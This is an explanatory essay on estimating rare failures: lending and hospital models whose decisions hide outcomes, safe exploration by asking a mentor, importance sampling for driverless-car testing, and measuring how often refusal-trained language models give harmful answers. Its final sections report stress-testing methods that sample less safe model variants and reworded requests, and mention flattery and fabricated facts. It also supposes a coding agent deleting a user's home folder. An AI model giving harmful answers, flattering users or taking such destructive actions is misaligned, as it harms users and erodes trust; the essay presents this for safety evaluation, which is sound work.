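Wei considers a lender who knows nothing about individual applicants and has to learn what share of them repay. Each repaid loan earns 1 − c and each default costs c, so lending is profitable if the share who repay is greater than c. If the lender values future profits less than present ones, the best policy is to lend to everyone at first and stop permanently once the results are bad enough. The standard for continuing becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, because the lender learns less from each additional loan. Even this policy sometimes stops after early bad luck although lending would have been profitable, as in the hot stove effect.

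If the lender cares only about average profit over an infinite future, the best policy never stops lending entirely, because any finite cost of learning averages out to zero. Wei assumes that the share who repay never changes. In practice it may change, and a lender that has stopped lending would not find out. This is a reason to keep making a few exceptions even when stopping maximizes the calculated discounted profit.

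Where nobody will accept random exceptions, the alternatives require stronger assumptions. Lenders often guess how rejected applicants would have behaved. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that this improved their scoring models only modestly, and that correcting how lenders evaluate the models was much more promising. Valdrighi and colleagues instead train on the worst plausible outcome for each rejected applicant, which limits how far each retraining step can stray from the result that complete data would give. The limit is looser when the lender knows less about the rejected applicants. To predict neurological recovery, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses medical experts' judgements of what would have happened to patients whose treatment left the outcome unknown.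 It describes these judgements as imperfect but clinically meaningful.

### Predictions that prevent their own outcome

A hospital's prediction model can hide the outcome that would show whether it was right, even though it doesn't block anything. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. More effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate, so the hospital may abandon it.

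Suppose a model issues alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the alerts, 50 of those 100 would have had the event, along with 10 of the other 900. The alerts lead doctors to treat 75 more patients, and treatment lowers each one's risk by 40 percentage points, which prevents 30 events. Now 20 of the patients with alerts have the event. The model's precision therefore appears to be 20% instead of 50%, and its recall appears to be 67% (20 of 30) instead of 83% (50 of 60).

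Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that adds the prevented events back. It begins by estimating how much the model changed the overall event rate:

effect of the model = (effect of treatment × share treated) after deployment − (effect of treatment × share treated) before deployment

If doctors treated 5% of patients before and 12.5% after, this is −0.40 × 0.125 − (−0.40 × 0.05) = −0.03, or 30 fewer events per 1,000 patients. The corrected precision is then:

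observed precision − effect of the model / share of patients with alerts

This gives 0.20 + 0.03/0.10 = 50%, which is the correct precision. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered the risk by 20 points when it actually lowered it by 40, it would calculate a precision of 35%.

In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the model's real accuracy never changed, but when the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the observed recall was off by about 40% and the observed precision by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. These simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, which a hospital can't fully check. Most importantly, the hospital must have recorded everything that affects both who gets treatment and how they fare. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and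 a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, and it assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

### Harmful models that look accurate

Some hospitals use predictions to decide who should go without a treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a medical center wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts survival from the tumor's growth rate, then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn it from the patients who would have benefited.

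Suppose half the patients have slow tumors and half have fast ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow tumors and 50% of those with fast tumors survived for six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 70% for slow tumors and falls to 30% for fast ones, so overall survival drops from 60% to 50%. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients predicted to die sooner are now more likely to die within six months.

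Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases aren't unusual. They assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only one of two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. One group's treatment and outcomes are then unchanged, so any change in the AUC comes from the other group. Whether a higher AUC is good news depends on the old policy. If the center had treated nobody before it began treating the patients with the best prognosis, a higher AUC would mean those patients were living longer.

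Calibration, the other common check, doesn't solve the problem. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it can't have been useful for treatment decisions, because it hasn't changed anyone's outcome.

Retraining can entrench the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure, just below the 10% that a hospital requires to connect them to a machine that oxygenates their blood. Without it they die, and after retraining on those deaths, the model estimates their chance at 0%. If the machines later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital could not learn this from its own data.

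### Withholding predictions from some patients

Hospitals could copy Stripe and hide the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that once a model is part of standard care and doctors rely on it, withholding it may put those patients at risk. Stripe's exceptions cost money, but hiding a warning could lead to a patient's death, which can't be compensated.

In the sepsis-like example above, the model prevents 3 events for every 100 patients, so hiding its output for 2% of 100,000 patients would let about 60 preventable events occur. It would also produce about 200 hidden alerts, enough to measure the model's precision to within about 7 percentage points. Sixty events is a lot of harm to accept to check a model already known to work. But the radiotherapy policy caused ten additional deaths for every 100 patients, and its rising AUC would have reassured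 anyone monitoring it. Hiding that model's output for some patients and treating them as before would have protected them.

The objection is therefore strongest when there is already good evidence that a model helps, and a new model has none. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that compare how patients fare in hospitals, units or teams that start using the model and in those that don't. They acknowledge that these trials are expensive, sometimes unethical and often so slow that the model is out of date by the end. But a trial run when a model is first introduced denies patients nothing shown to help them, and it can also measure the effect of the treatment that the model prompts. Ansari and colleagues' correction could then use that measurement for routine monitoring, as long as the treatment's effect stays the same.

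### Why guaranteed optimality risks destruction

Random exceptions are a poor way to learn about a failure that allows no recovery. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show how serious the conflict between safety and learning is for an agent that learns by acting. They study asymptotically optimal agents. Under the strongest definition, such an agent eventually does as well as any policy could from its current position, in every environment that a computer program could describe. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because an agent stuck in an inescapable trap also counts as optimal if nothing better is possible from there.

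They prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen to such an agent or become permanently inaccessible to it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, this means the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. They use the word "incapacitated" because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

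The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried a course of action 50 times, always with poor results. A computer program could describe an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st try. An agent that never made that try would not be optimal in that environment, so its guarantee requires it to try again. The same argument applies after any number of tries. If each try carries at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

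The theorem assumes that the agent is never reset and that no course of action in the real environment yields near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also depends on the agent not ruling out any computable environment, however implausible. As a child, one of the paper's three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

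An agent can avoid this by accepting that it may miss something. In an example from the paper, a Bayesian agent can, at each step, take a reward of 1/2 or try a button that might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially thinks there is an even chance that the button will never give a reward. Trying the button at the first step is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the button will ever give a reward at 1 in 103. It then does better to stop trying, though this means it will never find out if the button starts giving rewards later.

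### Asking a mentor instead of trying

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, who chooses the actions whenever the agent expects to learn enough from watching. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to them. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but must be trustworthy. The researchers accept that a mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions would be better if the mentor could be trusted to recognise them as they arise. They doubt that this holds in many complex environments, where a mentor might not recognise a complex and unfamiliar course of action as dangerous, even if they would never take it themselves.

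Mentee relies on calculations over every computable environment, which no real system could carry out. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces these calculations with a simpler assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, using it in a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, where L is a constant. The agent never observes how risky an action was and learns only from the mentor's answers.

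This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. The mentor's policy might follow a different rule in each of a huge number of small regions, and the agent would have to guess in every region where it hadn't asked. They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes aren't catastrophic.

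Under these assumptions, their algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. Learning to predict the mentor limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's total added chance of catastrophe relative to the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

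*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing as well as it can from there. This doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor. It can meet that guarantee without ever trying something better that the mentor doesn't know about.

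The agent may need help for a very long time. Over T steps, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit for two dimensions and a million steps is 100,000 questions, or one step in ten. For ten dimensions it is about 530,000 questions, and even over a billion steps it is still 39% of the steps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

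They also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. A coding agent about to delete a temporary directory might find thousands of similar deletions that its mentor had approved, but miss that one variable has been redefined and now points to the user's home folder. It would then go ahead without asking the mentor.

The mentor also has to be safe almost always. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists for it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), which presents another agent that hands control to mentors, points out that a mentor may inherit a situation created by the agent's earlier actions. A programmer who is careful with deletions might still make a mistake when taking over halfway through a task.

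*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. Abstaining gives a reward of zero, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 and risks a loss of any size. If every situation the agent meets is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to learn where acting would help.

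## Simulating rare failures and correcting for the bias

A tester with a simulator can create dangerous situations on purpose, count the failures, and weight each one by how common its situation is in real use. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and they call the distribution the tester samples from the proposal distribution.

Suppose one real task in 1,000 involves a folder containing a junction. A coding agent run on 1,000 ordinary tasks would encounter about one, so a tester runs it 1,000 times on disposable virtual machines and puts a junction in the folder in half of the runs. The agent loses data in 50 of the 500 runs with a junction and in none of the others. Each run with a junction has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000 tasks.

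### The variance and the ideal proposal

Let μ be the true failure rate, let f(x) be 1 if situation x leads to a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(x) be the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the average of f(x) × w(x) over n draws. The variance of one draw is its average square minus the square of its average, and averaging n independent draws divides this by n:

variance of the estimate = [average of f(x) × w(x)² under q − μ²] / n

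The average of f(x) × w(x)² under q equals the average of f(x) × w(x) under p, by the weighting identity. The variance is therefore small if the weights are small where real failures tend to happen, which requires the proposal to produce those situations much more often than they occur in the real world.

The best possible proposal is:

q(x) = f(x) × p(x) / μ

The ideal proposal distribution produces only failures, each in proportion to how often it really occurs. Every weight then equals μ, the true probability of failure, so a single draw gives the exact answer and the variance is zero. But calculating those weights requires knowing μ, which is what the tester wants to find, and drawing only failures requires knowing in advance which situations cause them. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls this proposal perfect "but unattainable".

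Making failures more common in a simulation is not enough to estimate their probability well. Owen considers a software project with ten tasks of random length, which takes about 18 days on average, and asks how often it would take more than 70. Making every task four times as long produced a useless estimate, because the effective sample size was only 4.9 out of 10,000 draws and one draw had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, this gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1%, and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than that of plain sampling.

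### A probability of 2.87 in ten million

Suppose a failure occurs when a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 5. The probability of failure, μ, is 2.87 in ten million. With plain sampling, an estimate of μ from n draws has a relative standard error of about 1/√(nμ), so an error of 10% takes 100/μ, or about 350 million draws.

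A tester could instead sample from the same bell curve shifted right to centre on 5. About half the draws are then failures. The weight of a draw is e^(12.5 − 5x), which is 3.7 in a million at x = 5 and 2.5 in 100 million at x = 6. The average of f(x) × w(x)² is e^25 times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, or 6.68μ². Subtracting μ² leaves a variance of 5.68μ² per draw. Reaching a 10% error therefore requires 5.68/0.1², or about 570 draws, roughly 600,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

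### When the proposal misses a failure region

Suppose that values below −5 are failures too, which doubles the true rate to 5.73 in ten million. A tester who doesn't know about the second region and keeps sampling around 5 will get an estimate of about 2.87 in ten million, half the true rate. After a million draws, the apparent 95% margin of error will be about 0.5% of the estimate.

The estimator is still unbiased, but only because of runs so rare that nobody will ever see them. Fewer than one in 10²³ draws from the curve centred on 5 fall below −5, and each of those has a weight of at least 19 million billion. One such draw among a million would raise the estimated probability to at least 19 billion.

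| Proposal | Most likely result of a million draws | Draws needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0 | 174 million |
| Centred on 5 | About 2.87 in ten million | About 10²⁵ |
| Half centred on 5, half on −5 | About 5.73 in ten million | 570 |

The badly aimed proposal is therefore far worse than plain sampling, although half of its draws are failures and its estimated error is tiny. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, and warn that the tester could make a serious mistake that the usual diagnostics would not reveal. The true error can also be much larger than a half. If the second region began at −4, it would contain over 99% of the failures, and a proposal centred on 5 would still miss it.

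The standard error can't be used to detect the missing region because it is calculated only from the tester's draws. The average weight, a useful check on a log's coverage, doesn't help either. It would usually be far below 1 here even if there were no second region, because the proposal is designed to avoid ordinary values near 0.

The coding agent's tester could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent redefines the home folder's variable in one real task in 10,000, and deletes the home folder every time it does. This doubles the true failure rate to 2 in 10,000. But there is a 95% chance that it never happens in the 500 runs without a junction, in which case the tester reports 1 in 10,000 with an apparent margin of error of about 27%.

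If the tester knows about both regions, sampling from a mixture of proposals solves the problem. In *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026), a sampler aimed at one of four equally likely failure regions gave a quarter of the true probability with a small reported error, while a mixture aimed at all four stayed within 2% of the true value. Mixtures can be very large; Owen mentions one application with about 5,000 ways for an electrical grid to fail. But a mixture covers only the kinds of failure the tester has thought of or found. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates finding a failure from estimating how often failures happen. The usual search methods cover only a limited part of the failure space, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*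 (2026).

Another precaution is to take some draws, perhaps a tenth, from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents absurd estimates. But this doesn't find the missing region quickly. In the example with two regions, the tester would need about 35 million draws, on average, to get one below −5.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around the failures, adjust it until no known failure lies outside, and then search the enclosed area for every region the mixture should cover. A loose boundary makes the bound too high, but the method is designed never to leave out a failure. This guarantee requires that any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is plausible for a car that brakes too late, but it doesn't fit a directory junction, which isn't a more extreme version of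 an ordinary folder.

Missing a region matters less when a rough answer is enough. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example in which 1,000 draws almost always underestimate the probability by about 46%, and calls this arguably acceptable because the estimate has the right order of magnitude. But a tester who hasn't found the missing region can't rule out that it is larger than the one already found.

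### The cross-entropy method

Testers often don't know where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method finds a good place in stages, using a score that shows how close each draw came to failure:

1. Draw a sample from the current proposal, starting with the original distribution.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the highest-scoring draws pass, say the top 10%.
3. Weight those draws back to the original distribution and fit a new proposal to them.
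4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the real failure level, then draw a final sample and calculate the weighted estimate.

In the example with a single failure region above 5, the score is x itself. The top 10% of the first sample lie above 1.28 and average about 1.8, so the second proposal is centred there. The next centres are about 3.3, 4.8 and 5.2. The method reaches the failure region in four rounds, although the first sample would probably contain no failures.

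This works well when a few adjustable numbers describe the inputs and the failures lie close together. Owen tests it on two independent normal variables, using ten rounds of 1,000 draws. When a failure requires both variables to exceed 6, the proposal distribution moves towards the corner where failures occur. When a failure requires only one variable to exceed 6, there are two separate failure regions, but the proposal distribution moves towards only one of them, and the estimate is about half the true probability.

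### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting, a form of which engineers call subset simulation, also approaches failure in stages, but it doesn't need a formula for the proposal. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones:

1. Draw a sample from the original distribution and score each draw.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of the draws exceed, say 10%.
3. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the draws that passed.
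4. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the level. A standard rule for accepting changes keeps the sample faithful to the original distribution above that level.
5. Repeat until the next level would be beyond the failure threshold, then multiply the shares together.

For the probability that a normal variable exceeds 5, the levels would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. About 29% of the values above 4.75 also exceed 5, so the probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.287, or 2.87 in ten million. If the draws at each stage were independent, reducing the error to 10% would take about 40,000 draws in total. That is many more than the 570 for a well-aimed proposal, but the tester doesn't need to know where to aim. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the method needs more draws.

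Splitting suits complicated simulations in which danger builds up gradually, as when two cars get closer together. It can follow several failure regions at once, as long as some copies are heading for each. But Arief and colleagues point out that its accuracy depends on how well the random changes explore, and they knew of no proof that the practical version is efficient. Both methods also rely on the score. If an agent's commands look harmless until one follows a junction, the score may have no intermediate levels.

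### The curse of rarity in driving

Driving has been a major application of these methods because real crashes are so rare. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that nearly all the data contain little information about the events that matter, so a neural network may learn very little about safety even from a large dataset. They distinguish this curse of rarity from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe them.

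Neural networks learn by repeatedly estimating which change to their parameters would improve performance. Liu and Feng divide the data into critical and normal events and assume the normal ones contribute nothing to this estimate on average. Normal events still add noise, so removing them reduces the variance without changing the average. If one event in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. This figure also assumes the typical size of an event's contribution doesn't depend on whether it is critical, which they consider most plausible early in training. Deciding which events are critical is difficult, because the network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes.

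The two curses make each other worse. The variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few vehicles. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an opponent that gradually learns which moves lead to failure. In a small grid world where the agent failed about four times in 1,000, this method's estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. Its episodes were longer, however, so it used about one-ninth as many simulated steps. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) also adapts the proposal to the system's current situation to handle long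 sequences of decisions.

### Training other cars to cause crashes

The best-known driving study is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used recordings of real traffic to model how other drivers behave, then trained a neural network to make some simulated cars more dangerous. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that the most threatening car will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The other cars drive normally.

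The product of the weights could easily become unmanageable over a long drive, but a step in which everyone drives normally has a weight of 1. In the basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, 99.8% of steps were uncritical, so only a few affected the product. Feng and colleagues also left the uncritical steps out of the network's training, following the curse-of-rarity argument. They rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the crash estimate, because rewarding it for causing as many crashes as possible could have produced a poor proposal.

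The tested car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 drives among the hostile cars and 1.6 of every 10 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two sets of results agreed. Plain simulation needed 190 million drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, while the new method needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common among the hostile cars, but the number of drives needed fell by a smaller factor because the crashes' weights varied. The hostile cars also worked for testing a second driving system without being retrained, and reduced the number of drives needed about a thousandfold.

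One version of the training, which learned from drives generated by its own current policy, underestimated the crash rate. Crashes became more frequent as training went on, so it seemed to be working. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting all the training data with a fixed, more general policy. They could detect the error because they had also run 234 million drives in normal simulated traffic. A tester with a slower simulator might not have enough normal drives to compare against.

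They then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic. It took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a level of precision that they calculated would have required more than 20 million tests per track in normal traffic. The study varied the traffic and road layout but not other factors, such as the weather.

### What newer tests have added

In October 2026, members of the same group presented a method that outside organisations could use to test driverless cars without access to their software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a driving exam, which covers skills such as turning left across traffic, with a weighted estimate of the crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang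 and colleagues, 2026) applies the exam and the estimate to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 parts of the exam. In the part where a pedestrian crosses the road away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases, though the exam includes many difficult cases by design. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The tests also showed that the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

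These results show that the method can find unknown faults, but Autoware crashes too often to be a hard test of rare-event estimation. Plain simulation could estimate its crash rate with a 10% error in about 33,000 miles, but would need about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver.

The method could also miss the failures of a better car. It chooses a hostile move by multiplying the probability that a real driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash. The method estimates the second probability using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. If the car has a fault that no human driver shares, the method may seldom create the situations that expose it. Liu and colleagues include a setting that limits the effect of such errors, but they don't show how well it works for a very safe car with an unusual fault.

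### Comparing simulated and real traffic

Weighting corrects for the tester's choice of proposal but not for errors in the simulator's model of normal traffic. If simulated drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as real ones, the estimated number of crashes from cutting in will be about twice what it should be, however many drives the tester runs. Liu and Feng note that small absolute errors matter a great deal when a behaviour's probability is around one in a million.

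Testers can check the simulator by comparing its crashes with real ones. In the 2026 study, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. The mix of crash types also resembled Ann Arbor's.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Liu and colleagues adjusted the simulator to match real crash statistics. Each simulated driver sometimes overlooks a nearby vehicle, and the program repeatedly changes the probabilities of different human errors until the mix of crash types is close to the real one. A stronger check would compare the simulator with data not used in this adjustment, but Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with their simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights. The crash statistics also describe how people crash with one another, and people may react differently to a driverless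 car. A company with a long record on real roads, such as Waymo, could check whether its simulator predicts its own cars' crashes.

Researchers don't always make such checks. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real roads. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous driving distort how people behave, how vehicles move and how often different situations occur. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles.

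Test tracks can reveal physical effects that a simulator gets wrong, such as how a car responds to braking. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software on a track, and it passed the two parts of the exam they tried. They describe their track tests as a demonstration of feasibility, and two parts are far too few to estimate a crash rate.

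## Measuring how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a given request

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore lead to a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. If a model answers a request harmfully once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks once has a 99.9% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

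Testing a language model on a single fixed request doesn't require simulated traffic, which can be inaccurate in car tests, because the tester runs the same model that people will use. A tester with full access to the model can also calculate the exact probability of any answer, which makes the importance weights exact.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark and contained no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The researchers first collected one "greedy" answer to each request, generated by always picking the most probable token, and then 10,000 random answers to each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75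 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 answers per request, it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

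The last column counts a request if the model answers it harmfully at least once, so it doesn't show how often the models answer harmfully. If a model answers a request harmfully with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is 63% over 10,000 attempts. A request can therefore count towards Llama-3.1-8B's 74% even if the model refuses it 9,999 times out of 10,000.

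Which of two models is safer can depend on how many times people ask each question. Suppose that for 2% of requests, model A gives a harmful answer half the time, and that for 60% of requests, model B gives one once in 1,000 attempts. Neither model answers any other request harmfully. If people ask each question once, 1% of A's answers are harmful and only 0.06% of B's. But someone willing to ask each question 10,000 times will get a harmful answer to 2% of requests from A and 60% from B.

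### Sampling from a less safe variant

Measuring a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% by plain sampling takes a million answers to each request. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, drawing answers from a less safe variant of the same model that gives harmful answers much more often.

Suppose the original model begins to comply with a request once in 10,000 attempts, the variant does so half the time, and the two otherwise behave identically. If every answer that begins this way is harmful, 500 answers from the variant will include about 250 harmful ones, which can be weighted to estimate how often the original model gives a harmful answer. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model would produce no harmful ones 95% of the time.

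Real variants also differ from the original in how they continue an answer, and the weights of an answer's tokens multiply like those of an agent's successive commands. If each token's weight were 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would have an effective sample size of about 7.

Angell and colleagues keep the weights from becoming extreme in two ways. In the first, called switching, the variant writes only the opening of the answer and the original model writes the rest, so every token after the switch has a weight of 1. In the example, switching after 20 tokens would raise the effective sample size from 7 to about 820. Switching works well when the opening determines whether the model refuses, as it often does.

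The other is mixing, which draws each token from an average of the two models:

(1 − α) × variant's probability + α × original's probability

No token's weight can then exceed 1/α. A larger α makes the weights more stable but also makes harmful answers rarer.

The tester has to choose α, the switching point and how far the variant departs from the original. Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method to do this. They generate answers using random combinations of the three settings, then score every combination on a grid by the average of:

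h(x) × w(x) × ln q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge considers answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, w(x) is the answer's importance weight, and q(x) is the probability of that answer under the combination being scored. The highest score goes to the combination most likely to produce the harmful answers that the original model would give. Using a less safe variant doesn't always help, because its harmful answers may become less like the original's. The program can score a new combination without generating more answers, because it only needs to calculate the probabilities of the existing ones. Angell and colleagues used 10% of the requests to choose one combination for each model, then used that combination for all the requests. In their tests, the chosen combination had a smaller error than the alternatives for every model.

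### How accurate the estimates are

The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two problems that arise with harmless questions, flattering the user and making up facts. The reduction in answers needed was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

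The comparison with plain sampling is unreliable for the lowest rates because it leaves out every request for which plain sampling produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, only about a tenth of such sets of 10,000 contain a harmful answer, and those that do give an estimate of at least 1 in 10,000. A correct estimate from importance sampling would then look at least ten times too low.

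Some of the estimates are far too low to check by ordinary sampling. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer 5 times in a trillion. Confirming that the rate is no higher would take about 600 billion sampled answers, none of them harmful.

The estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the request. When another model reworded that request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the refusals, Phi-4's estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, but plain sampling showed the same pattern. In a test of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of their worst rewordings.

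*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for Angell and colleagues' method, run on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 answers per estimate. In three categories of request, where the original model's harmful answer rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the averages of five estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Plain sampling with the same total number of answers would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. However, the proposal in this test gave harmful answers only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the time, so in two of the categories it was no more harmful than the original model. This shows that the method's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of proposal.

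A better test of very low estimates uses events whose true probability is known. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of proposal on more than 300 such events, including whether particular tokens appear in a text. For token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to prepare the proposal. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2, a small model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not from 1 in 10 million.

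### Extrapolating from the variant to the original

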